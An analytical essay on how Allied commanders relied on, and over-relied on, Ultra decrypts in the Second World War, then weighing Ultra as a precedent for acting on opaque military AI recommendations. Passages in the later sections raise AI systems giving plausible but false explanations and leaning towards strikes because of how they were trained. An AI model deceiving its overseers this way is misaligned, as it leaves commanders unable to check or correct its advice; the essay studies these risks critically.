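On 22 January 1944 the Allies landed VI Corps, under Major General John Lucas, at Anzio, behind the German front and south of Rome. The landing surprised the Germans, and about 36,000 men were ashore by the end of the day. Lucas stopped to build up his force. Within about a week Kesselring had gathered some 70,000 men around the beachhead, and the Allies did not break out until late May. VI Corps had more than 29,000 casualties.

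F. W. Winterbotham blamed General Mark Clark, who commanded Fifth Army and was Lucas's superior. He said on television that Anzio was the first opportunity the Allies had lost in the war, because Clark had not taken advantage of the easy situation that Ultra revealed. Clark called the allegations "completely false" and later told a writer that he could hardly wait to get Ultra. Fournier (1983) takes Clark's side in *Influence of Ultra Intelligence Upon General Clark at Anzio*, a thesis at the US Army's staff college.

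Clark had access to Ultra, since Fifth Army had its own SLU, and someone under his command made good use of it in February. Hinsley thinks Ultra saved the beachhead that month by revealing in advance the time, direction and scale of Kesselring's counter-attack.

The argument is therefore about the first few days. Fournier argues that Ultra showed a very threatening German response, so Clark was right to keep VI Corps from spreading too thinly. Winterbotham thought it showed that the road to Rome was open. Both may be right, since there could be few Germans near Anzio on the first day and many on their way. An advance on Rome might have thrown Kesselring off balance, but it might also have left a small force strung out along 30 miles of road, where the arriving divisions could have cut it off. Even Fournier believes Clark could have pressed VI Corps to hold a much deeper beachhead.

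Neither man was a good witness, because Winterbotham was again relying on memory and Clark was defending his reputation. Fournier did not interview Clark, and he repeats Ralph Bennett's observation that no general left an account of how much he relied on Ultra. The accusation that Clark ignored Ultra fails on this evidence. Clark may still have been too cautious, perhaps partly because he had read about the German divisions coming towards him.

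### Churchill and the single decrypt

Churchill read selected decrypts every day and pressed his own conclusions on commanders. He knew the source well, but he often read a message by itself, without Hut 3's card indexes.

At the beginning of May 1941 Rommel failed to take Tobruk. General Friedrich Paulus, whom Berlin had sent to report on him, signalled that the troops were exhausted and short of supplies, and Bletchley read the message. Churchill urged Wavell to attack before the Germans could recover. Wavell attacked in mid-May, in Operation Brevity, and again in mid-June, in Operation Battleaxe, using tanks that had just arrived by convoy from Britain. Both attacks failed. Battleaxe lasted three days and the British lost 91 tanks. Within a week, Churchill replaced Wavell with General Claude Auchinleck.

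Paulus's account seems to have been true when he wrote it, but German officers in Africa had to plead for supplies from a distance. Deutsch points out that Rommel was under pressure to describe his weaknesses and needs to Berlin "in detail and with eloquence", which gave his opponents a great deal of information. It also meant that London was reading descriptions of his army by people with a reason to stress what it lacked. Hinsley notes that Bletchley was still reading only air force keys that spring, so London had few army messages to check these descriptions against. Patrols and air photographs had to find the anti-tank guns that did much of the damage in Battleaxe.

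Churchill's impatience was reasonable up to a point. A second German armoured division was arriving in Africa, and a delay would help Rommel as well as Wavell. But Auchinleck resisted similar pressure until November, and his offensive, Crusader, drove Rommel back to El Agheila by the end of the year. By then Ultra had helped the British to sink as many as half the ships sailing to supply Rommel, and was also revealing the movements of his formations for the first time. The comparison suggests that Wavell needed time more than he needed further intelligence about German difficulties.

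Churchill's government could also set Ultra aside for reasons of policy. From January 1941 decrypts showed the Germans preparing to attack Greece. Hinsley thinks the decrypts might have shown that no force Britain could spare from the Middle East would stop the attack. The government sent troops anyway, with Wavell's agreement, partly because it did not want to abandon an ally. All the main decision-makers could have known the source, and more decrypts would probably not have changed the decision.

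### Acting without cover

The American Ultra representatives found commanders strongly tempted to act on Ultra without cover. The messages were usually right. These commanders already knew the source and the rule they were breaking, so telling them more would not have helped.

The representatives did not count how often anyone gave in. One of them thought it important both to protect the source and to get "the last bit of exploitation" from it. A general could reasonably argue that cover took time while his men were under fire, and that the danger of the Germans changing their ciphers was remote and would mostly affect other people.

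At Medenine, in Tunisia, Montgomery could prepare openly for Rommel's attack without endangering Ultra. According to Deutsch, the message describing Rommel's plan reached Montgomery the evening before the battle, at about the same time as it reached Kesselring. On 6 March 1943 the British anti-tank guns were waiting, and Rommel lost about 50 tanks and broke off the attack that day. Hinsley finds that battlefield intelligence and air reconnaissance were already giving the British adequate information, so the Germans had an ordinary explanation for Montgomery's readiness. A commander who made the same preparations with only a decrypt to go on would have put the source at risk.

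### Rommel's surprises, 1941 and 1942

According to Deutsch, Rommel's first offensive surprised Wavell because Wavell had read Rommel's orders to wait until May 1941. The British even had to consider whether the Germans had discovered Ultra and were using it to deceive them.

This explanation may be too simple. An army commander's orders were not usually sent in the air force keys, and Hinsley's lecture does not mention such a decrypt. He concludes only that Ultra did nothing to prevent the surprise. Wavell had other reasons to expect a delay, especially the difficulty of supplying an army across the desert.

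Whatever its basis, the forecast had serious consequences. Wavell had sent his best troops to Greece and left a weak force in eastern Libya. Rommel took El Agheila on 24 March and launched his main attack a week later. By mid-April he had reached the Egyptian frontier and surrounded Tobruk, and his men had captured three British generals.

If Wavell did have a decrypt of the order, it was accurate, because Berlin had told Rommel to wait. Wavell would also have known the source. But he lacked experience of Rommel, who had been in Africa for only about six weeks and treated the order as advice. It was sensible to expect a general to obey his superiors and stay within reach of his supplies, and Rommel's attack also annoyed his own high command.

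The second surprise is harder to excuse. On 21 January 1942, a few weeks after the Crusader offensive forced him to retreat, Rommel attacked again, and by 6 February he had driven the British back to Gazala. Bletchley had lost the German army keys early in December, so British commanders who had just grown used to reading about the state of Rommel's units were judging his strength with much less evidence. That same month, the Germans began reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo.

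### Kasserine, February 1943

By February 1943 the Allies faced the Germans and Italians across a line of mountain passes in Tunisia. The US II Corps held the southern part, under the British First Army. Allied staffs expected an attack. Intercepts suggested it would come mainly through the passes near Kairouan, in the centre, perhaps with a supporting thrust further south at Faid. Part of the US 1st Armored Division waited behind the central passes.

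On 14 February German tanks came through Faid. They took Sidi bou Zid and cut off American troops on the hills around it, and a counter-attack failed to rescue them. In the next few days the Germans captured Sbeitla, broke through Kasserine Pass and nearly broke through at Thala. They withdrew on the night of 22 February. II Corps had lost more than 6,000 men and 183 tanks.

Howe concludes that the staff at Eisenhower's Allied Force Headquarters had foreseen when the attack would come but not where its main effort would fall. Eisenhower thought his head of intelligence, the British brigadier Eric Mockler-Ferryman, had relied too heavily on intercepted messages, and asked London for a replacement. London sent Kenneth Strong.

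Mockler-Ferryman has a good defence, because the Germans themselves had not settled on a plan. Rommel and General von Arnim, who commanded the other Axis army in Tunisia, each wanted the 10th Panzer Division for his own plans, and von Arnim's included an attack in the Fondouk area, near Kairouan. The attack of 14 February was meant only to push the Allies back from the eastern passes. Rommel did not propose his drive through the western mountains until 18 February, and the Italian high command then changed its objective. So a staff could be wrong to treat even an accurate decrypt as the German plan, because it might describe only what one general wanted that day.

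Hinsley adds that Ultra was much less complete in Tunisia than it had been in Egypt. Bletchley read the German army's messages between Tunisia and Rome only after considerable delay, and it did not break the key used within Tunisia until that February. Staffs used to fuller coverage could easily forget this.

The staffs also had enough evidence to correct their mistake on the first day. On 14 February prisoners identified the 10th Panzer Division near Sidi bou Zid, although Colonel B. A. Dickson, II Corps' head of intelligence, could not establish this during the battle. Howe thinks intelligence officers might have recognised the attack as the main effort rather than a diversion.

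The wording of reports made doubtful items hard to judge. On 13 February First Army told II Corps that "reliable sources" had reported that Rommel had been operated on in a Tunis hospital. This was false, and no one at II Corps could tell from the phrase what kind of source had made the mistake.

Ultra also helped to end the crisis. Howe records that it showed the Allies where the critical point would be, and reinforcements hurried to Thala. Eisenhower was right that his staff had relied too much on intercepts, but Ultra was valuable a week later, when Rommel had orders to reach a specific objective.

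### The Ardennes, December 1944

Strong was still Eisenhower's head of intelligence when the Germans attacked through the Ardennes on 16 December 1944. The US VIII Corps held 70 to 90 miles of this hilly, wooded country in Belgium and Luxembourg, which many Americans thought unsuitable for tanks. The Americans had about 70,000 casualties, and Pogue estimated in a 1980 talk, *The Ardennes Campaign*, that the attack delayed the Allied timetable by four to six weeks. He had written the US Army's official history of Eisenhower's command before he knew how Ultra worked.

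The Germans kept radio silence until the last week before their Ardennes attack, and some of their own senior officers learned the plan only then. Pogue argues that Allied staffs had become so used to getting the answer from Ultra that they had neglected the careful study of ordinary evidence. In 1946 and 1947 an assistant collected the intelligence reports of every American unit from the start of September 1944 to the day of the attack. Prisoners, patrols, spies and aircraft had given a good picture of the build-up, but staffs had found a harmless explanation for each part of it.

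| What the Allies learned | How they explained it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| German units had been moving into the Ardennes since September | They were replacing other units and getting used to the front in a quiet area, as American units did | Some of the units they were supposed to replace stayed |
| The Germans had strict orders to save petrol | They were about to run out | They were saving it for the attack |
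| The Germans had formed a new panzer army by October | It was a reserve to meet the next Allied offensive | It was preparing to attack |

Each explanation was plausible, but they all depended on the assumption that Ultra would have revealed an offensive. An officer who accepted three such explanations might therefore have wrongly felt that he had three independent reasons for confidence.

How much Ultra's silence should have reassured a commander depended on how likely Ultra was to pick up preparations for an attack. To take invented numbers, suppose he thought there was a 20% chance that the Germans were preparing a large attack. If Ultra would pick up such preparations nine times in ten, hearing nothing should have lowered his estimate to about 2%. If the Germans were using telephones and couriers, and Ultra would pick up the preparations only one time in ten, his estimate should have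 fallen only to about 18%. The second case was closer to the truth, because the Germans had fallen back to their own frontier, where they could do without radio more easily than in France.

Ultra also contained some signs of the offensive. SIGINT Historian (2025), a blog, prints the recollection of someone who discussed the surprise with Peter Calvocoressi, the head of the air section in Hut 3. Calvocoressi said that Hut 3 had already suspected an offensive, partly because German railway traffic had increased, but that as usual it left broad conclusions to others. Eisenhower's headquarters, whose job that was, drew none. The story is second-hand and flatters Hut 3. The National Archives' *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes* (1944) gives it some support. The head of MI6 sent this paper to the director of military intelligence on 28 December, twelve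 days after the attack. Its title shows that somebody by then thought Ultra had contained indications worth collecting, though they would have been much easier to find in hindsight.

The heads of intelligence later defended themselves to Pogue. Brigadier General Edwin Sibert, at Bradley's army group, said that Pogue would not hold him responsible if Sibert could reveal what information he had stopped receiving. Sibert had lost a source, but that was a reason to look harder at the others. The first words of his last report before the attack were "The enemy has had it". He explained that nobody had been reading his reports, so he had asked an editorial writer to make them more exciting.

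Dickson, by now at First Army, insisted that he had expected an attack by 17 December at the latest. Hodges, his commander, asked why, in that case, Dickson had been in Paris when the attack came. Dickson's report of 10 December had warned of an attack, but mostly placed it further north. He had also resisted intelligence from outside his own section and given the army's Ultra representative other work. Pogue doubts that First Army would have been ready even if Ultra had given a warning.

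Williams came closest to predicting the German attack. He reasoned correctly that if Hitler was directing the war, the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas, but he wrongly believed that the cautious von Rundstedt was in charge. His next report began, "How wrong I was".

These officers knew the source and could have worked out when it would fail, but VIII Corps and its divisions, which held the front, had mostly not been told about Ultra and so could not. Their patrols and prisoners supplied some of the evidence that higher staffs explained away, and the men at the front had no way of knowing that the staffs did so partly for lack of decrypts.

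Third Army took the German threat in the Ardennes seriously even though Ultra had not warned of an attack. Koch's officers were still identifying German units without Ultra. On 9 December he told Patton about the build-up opposite VIII Corps, although it was outside Third Army's area, and Patton had his staff begin planning for a German attack there. When the Germans attacked again on 31 December, further south, Ultra gave some warning, and the Allies were better prepared.

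### What people could have noticed at the time

Pogue's assistant read the 1944 reports knowing where the attack had come. The staffs who first received them also had reports about other places, and many alarming signs had led to nothing. In every case, something visible beforehand, or early enough to matter, should have prompted a question, though it would be unfair to expect the staffs to have predicted each disaster.

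| Case | What was visible | What someone could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Arnhem | The estimate became more hopeful on general grounds, while the Dutch kept reporting the SS troops | Who has seen these two divisions anywhere else? |
| Anzio | The Germans near the beaches were few, but others were on their way | How far can the corps go before they arrive? |
| Churchill and Wavell | The case for attacking rested heavily on one report by an officer describing shortages | What did he want from Berlin, and what has changed since? |
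| Acting without cover | An order gave details that no patrol, prisoner or photograph could explain | How will the Germans think we learned this? |
| Rommel, 1941 | He took El Agheila a week before his main attack | Is he still waiting for May? |
| Kasserine | Prisoners from the 10th Panzer Division appeared in the south | Is this the main attack? |
| Ardennes | Several unusual German moves each needed a separate harmless explanation | What would we expect to see if an attack were coming? |

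The question for Anzio is the least useful, because nobody could have answered it with confidence. Asking the question about El Agheila might have gained Wavell only a few days, and he had few troops to move. At Arnhem and in the Ardennes, the staffs had more time and several independent sources.

Over-reliance also showed in how a headquarters worked. One Ultra representative, quoted in the NSA synthesis, warned colleagues that it was easy to lose touch with other sources and to believe that Ultra would supply everything they needed. He blamed inertia, since using a decrypt was so much less trouble than sifting other evidence. A commander could have checked for this by asking his intelligence staff what they would have concluded without that week's Ultra.

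A change in German radio procedure was another warning. The Allies learned well in advance that the German army would change its system of radio call-signs on 1 November 1944. According to Howe, the change made it much harder for American field units to identify German formations. Specialists held a conference about the problem at Bradley's army group on 10 December, six days before the Ardennes attack. Because the staffs now had more trouble with the less secret radio traffic as well, they should have put less trust in the quiet on the air.

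The German navy made a similar mistake with the British ciphers it was reading. Deutsch thinks it neglected other sources, and that the U-boats suffered terribly for it in May 1943, after the British had changed the ciphers. He considers British naval intelligence less prone to over-reliance than that of the other services, perhaps because the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre handled decrypts together with direction finding, air photographs, sightings by ships and aircraft, and agents' reports.

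## Judging Ultra as a precedent for unexplained direction from AI systems

The staffs who trusted Ultra too far in December 1944 at least knew what it was, and could have worked out when it would fail. Commanders may now get advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose workings nobody can fully explain to them. Ultra looks like a precedent for acting on such advice, and the argument from it has three steps:

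1. Allied commanders acted well on guidance whose grounds they did not know.
2. Direction from a capable AI system is similar in the ways that matter.
3. So commanders may rightly carry it out without an explanation.

Writers on military AI defend parts of this argument. Laird (2026), in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, treats the wartime contest between ciphers and codebreaking machines as an early version of today's competition in AI. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, come close to the argument's conclusion, though their historical example is the American Civil War.

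"AI" is too broad a term for the comparison with Ultra. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military systems by task, separating those that process intelligence from those that recommend targets, and argue that an objection to one kind may not apply to another. Likewise, Ultra may be a precedent for one kind and not another, because believing a program that finds tanks in a photograph takes a different sort of trust from following one that recommends an offensive.

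### Who acted without knowing why

Most of Ultra's famous successes do not support the case for following unexplained direction from AI systems, because the commanders knew the source. Montgomery at Medenine, Bradley at Mortain and Patton in France knew that the intelligence came from decrypted enemy messages, and could find out what it was likely to miss.

The cases that do fit the comparison involve people who did not receive Ultra. Convoy commanders steered round U-boats that nobody had mentioned to them, tank crews drove to Carentan without knowing what was coming, and pilots bombed a village because it was on the day's list. They did well because each order was complete enough to carry out correctly without knowing the reason. A mistaken order of this kind would usually have done little harm. Someone higher up also knew the reason and could change the order when it no longer applied.

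Officers did worse when they had to work out what the missing reason implied. Broome guessed that Tirpitz was close and took his destroyers away from convoy PQ 17. Lathbury left the SS troops out of his plan for the Arnhem bridge because he could not tell that the report about them was based on a German order.

"Acted well" can also mean either that a decision was reasonable or that it turned out well. A convoy commander who turned south acted reasonably whether or not there were U-boats to the north, because he had good grounds for trusting the Admiralty. Its officers had evidence, were on his side and would have to answer for their mistakes. The record therefore supports only the claim that subordinates can act well on complete orders from people who know the reasons, which is narrower than the claim the argument needs.

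### Why the precedent is tempting

Soldiers obey unexplained orders every day. A platoon ordered to hold a crossroads until nightfall seldom hears why, and the company commander who passed on the order may not know either. An army could not fight if everyone waited for an explanation. It makes no difference to the platoon whether the order began with a decrypt, a general's hunch or a computer's recommendation. Anyone who objects only to the computer has to explain why a reason the platoon never hears should matter to it.

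Commanders also rely on experts whose methods they cannot check. Senior officers at the Admiralty came to trust Hinsley's traffic analysis without learning how to do it, largely because of his record. An AI system could build a longer record than he did, because a staff can test it on exercises and past campaigns before any lives depend on it. The sceptic in the earlier track-record calculation thought there was only a 10% chance that his channel was the kind that is right nine times in ten. If he tested it on twenty past cases and it got eighteen right, he could be more than 99% confident that it was.

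Insisting on reasons can also lead to deaths. In June 1940 the Operational Intelligence Centre distrusted Hinsley's reports partly because his method was new, and HMS Glorious got no warning, not even a qualified one, before it was sunk.

This argument defends the platoon well, but the general less well. The platoon can obey without knowing the reasons for an order because somebody further up knows them. That person can stop an action that rests on a mistake, as the Ultra representative at IX Tactical Air Command did when a wing wanted to bomb Lessay, and can answer for the order afterwards. If the general also acts without knowing the reasons, nobody can do either.

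Soldiers who obey a general who has used an AI system and understood its reasons are in much the same position as those who followed orders based on Ultra without receiving it themselves. A general who obeys the system itself has no close wartime parallel. The closest case is Admiral Tovey's trust in Hinsley, but Tovey could bring Hinsley aboard his flagship and question him.

### Grant, Sherman and the "alien oracles"

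Andrew Hill holds a chair of management at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an army officer at Cyber Command. Their article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks begins with General Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant marched away from his supply lines to attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but did his part, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI systems to put future commanders in Sherman's position.

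They reason that AI systems can find patterns in far more data than people can, and can practise against themselves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go within hours by playing against itself. Because such systems do not depend on human habits, their most creative ideas will be the hardest for people to follow. When the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, Go masters at first took one of its best moves for a mistake. A system may explain its advice, but the explanation could be comforting and false, and nobody would have time to check it in battle.

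A commander must then either act on advice he does not understand or risk losing to an enemy who uses AI better. Hill and Blair doubt that training officers to be sceptical would solve this, because scepticism takes time. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders took longer to decide because they questioned the system's logic.

One proposed alternative to blind trust comes from artillery, where a mission goes ahead only when independently calculated firing solutions agree. Several AI systems, developed independently, would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if they agreed on it. If they disagreed, a person would look for the cause.

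Vicksburg is an odd example for this argument because Sherman knew what Grant intended and understood it well enough to say how it might fail. He disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and it came from a man he knew, who had reasons and could have defended them. Hamilton and Broome are closer to the case Hill and Blair have in mind, since they obeyed orders they could not make sense of, and PQ 17 lost most of its ships. Vicksburg also counts against the principle that creative advice must be hard to understand, because Grant's idea was surprising but can be explained in one sentence.

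Board games are easier for a machine than war because the rules do not change, both players can see the whole board, and the result usually shows which side played better. A machine can also learn a game by playing it many times, but a general cannot replay a campaign to train it.

The proposal to compare several systems is more promising, but it works only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three systems is wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together once in a thousand cases. If half of each system's mistakes come from something they share, such as an outdated database, all three will be wrong together about once in twenty cases. A commander who saw only that the systems agreed could not tell which situation he was in. Ultra representatives created the same problem when they guided the Y staff, whose conclusions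 then agreed with Ultra because of that guidance and did not independently confirm it.

When systems disagree, a person has to decide between them, and by Hill and Blair's own account that person cannot follow the reasoning of any of them. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes this difficulty in Ukraine, where commanders use a system called Delta to see the battlefield and direct artillery but cannot see inside the "black box" when systems conflict. Disagreement can still be quite useful, because a commander could take it as a reason to choose a cautious, reversible action.

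### Withheld reasons and unavailable reasons

AI direction resembles Ultra more closely in some respects than in others, and the answer changes with what the system does.

| | Ultra | AI that identifies things | AI that recommends action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the reasons | Some people in the chain of command | Perhaps nobody can trace the computation, but people can examine the same evidence | Perhaps nobody |
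| What the message contains | Mostly facts about what the enemy had written | A claim of fact | A plan, or a forecast of what people will do |
| Could the source have aims of its own? | The Germans were not writing for Allied readers, and Bletchley was on the Allies' side | The enemy may deceive it | Its training may have rewarded something the commander does not want |
| When errors show | Often within days | When somebody looks | Sometimes never |
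| Who else can check | Patrols, prisoners, photographs, Y | Similar sources, if the system has not already used them | Few people, and seldom in time |

Someone in the Allied chain of command knew the reasons behind Ultra intelligence and withheld them. Norman Denning could have listed his grounds for thinking Tirpitz was still in harbour. People could even check the results from the machines at Bletchley. If a bombe suggested an Enigma setting, the staff could try it on a message, and the right setting produced German. Historians can still go back to the signals, as they did to show that no known decrypt had named Coventry.

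Reasons are *unavailable* when no person in the chain of command can state or check them. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* warns that AI processes can be opaque even to their developers. An article in Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, goes further, arguing that the commander who authorises an AI targeting decision, the lawyers who assess it and any court that later tries the case cannot know its basis. In the Ultra case, one added sentence would have told Hamilton that nobody knew whether Tirpitz had sailed, but no one can add the reasons for an AI decision if nobody knows them.

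The reasons for an AI system's recommendation are not always unknowable "by design". A program may show the photographs and intercepts behind a recommendation even if nobody can say how it weighed them, and a staff officer can then consider whether the same evidence would have convinced him. People are not fully transparent either, as Hinsley's pupils at the Admiralty found. The reasons are seriously out of reach when there is too much evidence for anyone to read, or when what the system displays is not what produced its answer.

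A false explanation from an AI system partly resembles wartime cover. When Allied Force Headquarters suggested attributing a tank estimate to photographs, the reader was likely to trust the figure for the wrong reason. But the staff officer who wrote it knew the true source and could warn the reader if that source became unreliable. When an AI system gives a believable but false explanation, there may be nobody who knows the true one.

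One way to keep reasons available is to have a person work out the answer separately. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, the Israeli military has said it aims for a complete match between the recommendations of Gospel, a system that generates targets for its aircraft, and those of a human analyst. A match would be a safeguard if the analyst worked without seeing the machine's answer, but it would show much less if he saw that answer first.

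### Facts and plans

An intelligence report leaves the decision to the commander, whereas direction makes at least part of it for him. When Hut 3 told Montgomery that the SS divisions were to refit around Arnhem, it left him to decide what to do about them, so its staff did not have to defend a plan.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) compares two kinds of AI output. If a system identifies an object as an enemy vehicle, its operators can in principle check, and retrain the system if it was wrong, so past accuracy is a sensible basis for trusting it. If the system infers what the enemy intends, or proposes a plan, there may be nothing to check at the time of decision. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between "puzzles", which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and "mysteries", which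 do not.

A 2020 Brookings paper makes a related distinction between prediction, which means filling in missing data, and judgment, which means deciding how much each outcome is worth. At Arnhem, Ultra helped fill in the German order of battle. Montgomery and his superiors had to decide how many lives were worth risking to reach the Rhine, and no improvement in prediction would have answered that question.

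Some predictions are also harder than others. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, separates forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts of human behaviour, for which people lack accurate models and directly observed data. Rommel's early attack in 1941 shows how hard it is to forecast human behaviour. If Wavell did read the orders to wait, he had better information about his opponent than most forecasters have, and he still misjudged when Rommel would attack.

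The Admiralty's orders to convoys, which were written by people, are the closest thing in the Ultra record to unexplained plans. Orders to change route, which were simple and easy to reverse, worked well. The order to scatter convoy PQ 17, which the escort could not undo, worked very badly.

An AI system can shape a decision without issuing a plan. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left and whose screen shows a single building highlighted by the AI. He is free to refuse, but he never sees the options the system left out. Talbert wants military doctrine to require that such systems show alternatives and some indication of uncertainty.

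Hut 3 also chose what to send to field commands, but the American representatives there knew this. An officer who sees one building highlighted by an AI system may not realise that the system made a choice.

### Whether the source has aims of its own

Readers who believed the intelligence came from Boniface, an imaginary agent, had reason to doubt his motives, whereas the writer of a decrypted message did not know that the Allies would read it. German officers still had their own aims when they wrote, and Churchill misjudged Paulus's report partly because Paulus was asking Berlin for help. But the people who handled the decrypts before they reached commanders wanted the Allies to win.

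In *Trust in AI*, a paper for RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) note that trust normally involves a belief in the other party's goodwill as well as its competence. Their paper covers only "narrow AI", meaning programs that do a single task. Since it makes little sense to ask about the goodwill of such a program, they define trust in AI as expectations about its performance, with no assumption about motive.

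Armed forces have since moved beyond systems of that kind. In the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the military combined Anthropic's general-purpose language model Claude with Palantir's Maven targeting system, according to a Washington Post report that Georgia Tech (2026) cites. Motive is harder to leave out of the definition when a system can do many things and its developers cannot fully specify what it should do in each situation.

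This can matter even if a system has no intentions like a person's. If its training rewarded finding valid targets, its recommendations may lean towards attacking when a commander would have preferred to wait. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares hypothetical human analysts who identify a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that identifies fifty in a day. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back, sometimes because they could not attack everything. Shereshevsky, a specialist in those laws, worries that identifying targets faster will remove that restraint without anyone breaking a rule.

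The enemy can also corrupt a source, a possibility the British briefly had to consider when Rommel attacked early. CSET lists deception among the causes of bad data for AI systems, and the essay on Ukraine describes persistent Russian electronic warfare against command systems. A commander who receives only the system's conclusion will struggle to tell interference from an ordinary mistake.

### How soon errors show, and who could catch them

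Ninth Army learned within a week that Ultra had been right about the garrison at Brest. Commanders will seldom find out so clearly whether an AI system's plan was right. Pfaff notes that a failed plan may still have been the best available, and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. The twenty test cases that convinced the sceptic would not help him if he could not tell which plans had been right.

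Fast systems also allow mistakes to accumulate before anyone sees the results. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to the Post's report. If, hypothetically, 2% of those targets had come from faulty records, American forces would have made 20 wrong strikes before a staff could study the first day's damage. Ultra was slower because an SLU officer had to decipher each signal, often by hand.

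*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that on the first day of the war a strike hit a primary school at Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding alone does not show whether AI helped choose the target.

Ultra's recipients could compare it with patrols, prisoners, air photographs and Y. A modern AI system may already have used the equivalents of all these sources. Klare describes Maven as a program for data fusion, and Gospel's users feed it drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Combining sources makes the system's answer better informed but leaves fewer independent sources to test it against. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the Israeli military used AI more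 for speed than for accuracy. It argues that commanders need to understand how a model chose a target and to corroborate that target with other intelligence.

There may also be fewer people to notice a mistake. An American corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to a later CSET report. The same report quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. His statement doesn't establish how much they will know when they decide.

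Pfaff, drawing on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a system that seldom fails. Allied staffs made a similar mistake with Ultra before the Ardennes offensive.

### Experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel

The Ultra record cannot show how officers would treat advice from a machine. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this in two experiments, published in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They wanted to know whether military personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective or distrust it because of its limitations, according to their University of Haifa project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

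The two experiments used a close replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions, copying its interface and functions. The participants, 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total, decided whether to approve possible strikes. The intelligence came either from the AI system or from human intelligence officers, and the expected harm to civilians varied.

In the first experiment, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than an AI system, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. The researchers call this *algorithmic aversion*, the reverse of *automation bias*, in which people defer too readily to a machine. In the second experiment, they added explanatory information. A reader of the paper, commenting on the Schneier on Security blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), described it as three points of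 source data for each strike. According to Shereshevsky, the extra detail eliminated the gap between the two groups, but the paper's abstract reports only reduced aversion.

These results support part of the case for explanation. The explanations were evidence about the target, as far as the reader's description goes, and did not require anyone to understand the model's internal calculations. A designer could provide something similar now, and it is close to what Hut 3 gave its recipients.

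A higher approval rate does not necessarily mean better decisions. If the explanations made people equally willing to approve good and bad recommendations, they would do little to help the enemy's civilians. The same reader noted that approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, traits unrelated to the quality of the intelligence. The researchers do, however, report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation.

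The finding of no automation bias also comes from a comparison with human analysts, so it shows that the participants did not prefer the machine's advice. They could still have accepted both kinds of advice too easily.

Accounts from the field suggest otherwise. Another commenter quoted the paper's summary of reports on Lavender, a system that identified more than 37,000 people as targets early in the Gaza war. Some operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The NZ Herald reported a dispute inside the Israeli military over whether officers were checking AI recommendations closely enough.

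The two kinds of evidence may both be right. A participant in an experiment considers a few cases, knows that researchers are watching and has no commander demanding more targets. An operator in a war may have seen hundreds of recommendations that seemed to work. With Ultra, too, early doubt gave way to over-reliance. An experiment that measures people only once would miss such a change. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

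Experiments with other tasks have had different results. In one set described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI advice made no detectable difference, apparently because the participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. People may resist a machine's advice, follow it or ignore it, depending on how much other information they have.

### What a designer could copy

Several Ultra practices would be useful to someone designing an AI system for a headquarters, because they helped people judge the source as well as hide it.

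| What the Allies did | A version for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Hut 3 reported what decrypts contained and mostly left estimates to others | Show separately what the sources contain and what the system has inferred, with a link to each source |
| Trained representatives explained Ultra to American commands and told generals what they could not do with it | Give each headquarters a qualified operator on loan from outside, who can say when the system is unsuitable |
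| Oscar Koch kept the officers who identified German units away from Ultra | Keep a few analysts working without the system, and compare their conclusions with it |
| Aircraft had to sight a target before others attacked it | Require a recent observation of the target that the system did not supply |
| The representative at Ninth Army gave his figure for Brest before anyone had counted the prisoners | Record predictions in advance and score them under current conditions |
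| Recipients could learn that Ultra missed messages sent by land-line | Tell users what the system cannot detect, so that they do not mistake silence for safety |

CSET recommends some of the same measures. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass examinations, units would be recertified regularly, and a "responsible AI officer" in each unit would record and report failures. The experience of the Ultra representatives suggests that this officer's job would be demanding.

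Koch's method would probably be the hardest to keep up. His colleagues thought it wasteful in 1944, and a force that buys an AI system to replace 2,000 people with 20 will not want to pay for a second staff. The force could still learn how often the system and the analysts disagree by using a second staff on only a sample of decisions.

Under the reconnaissance rule, the Allies mainly wanted the enemy to see the aircraft, and any check on the decrypt was a bonus. With an AI system, the main purpose would be to check the system's direction. The check at Marburg took a few hours, which may be too long for a moving target but would be acceptable for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

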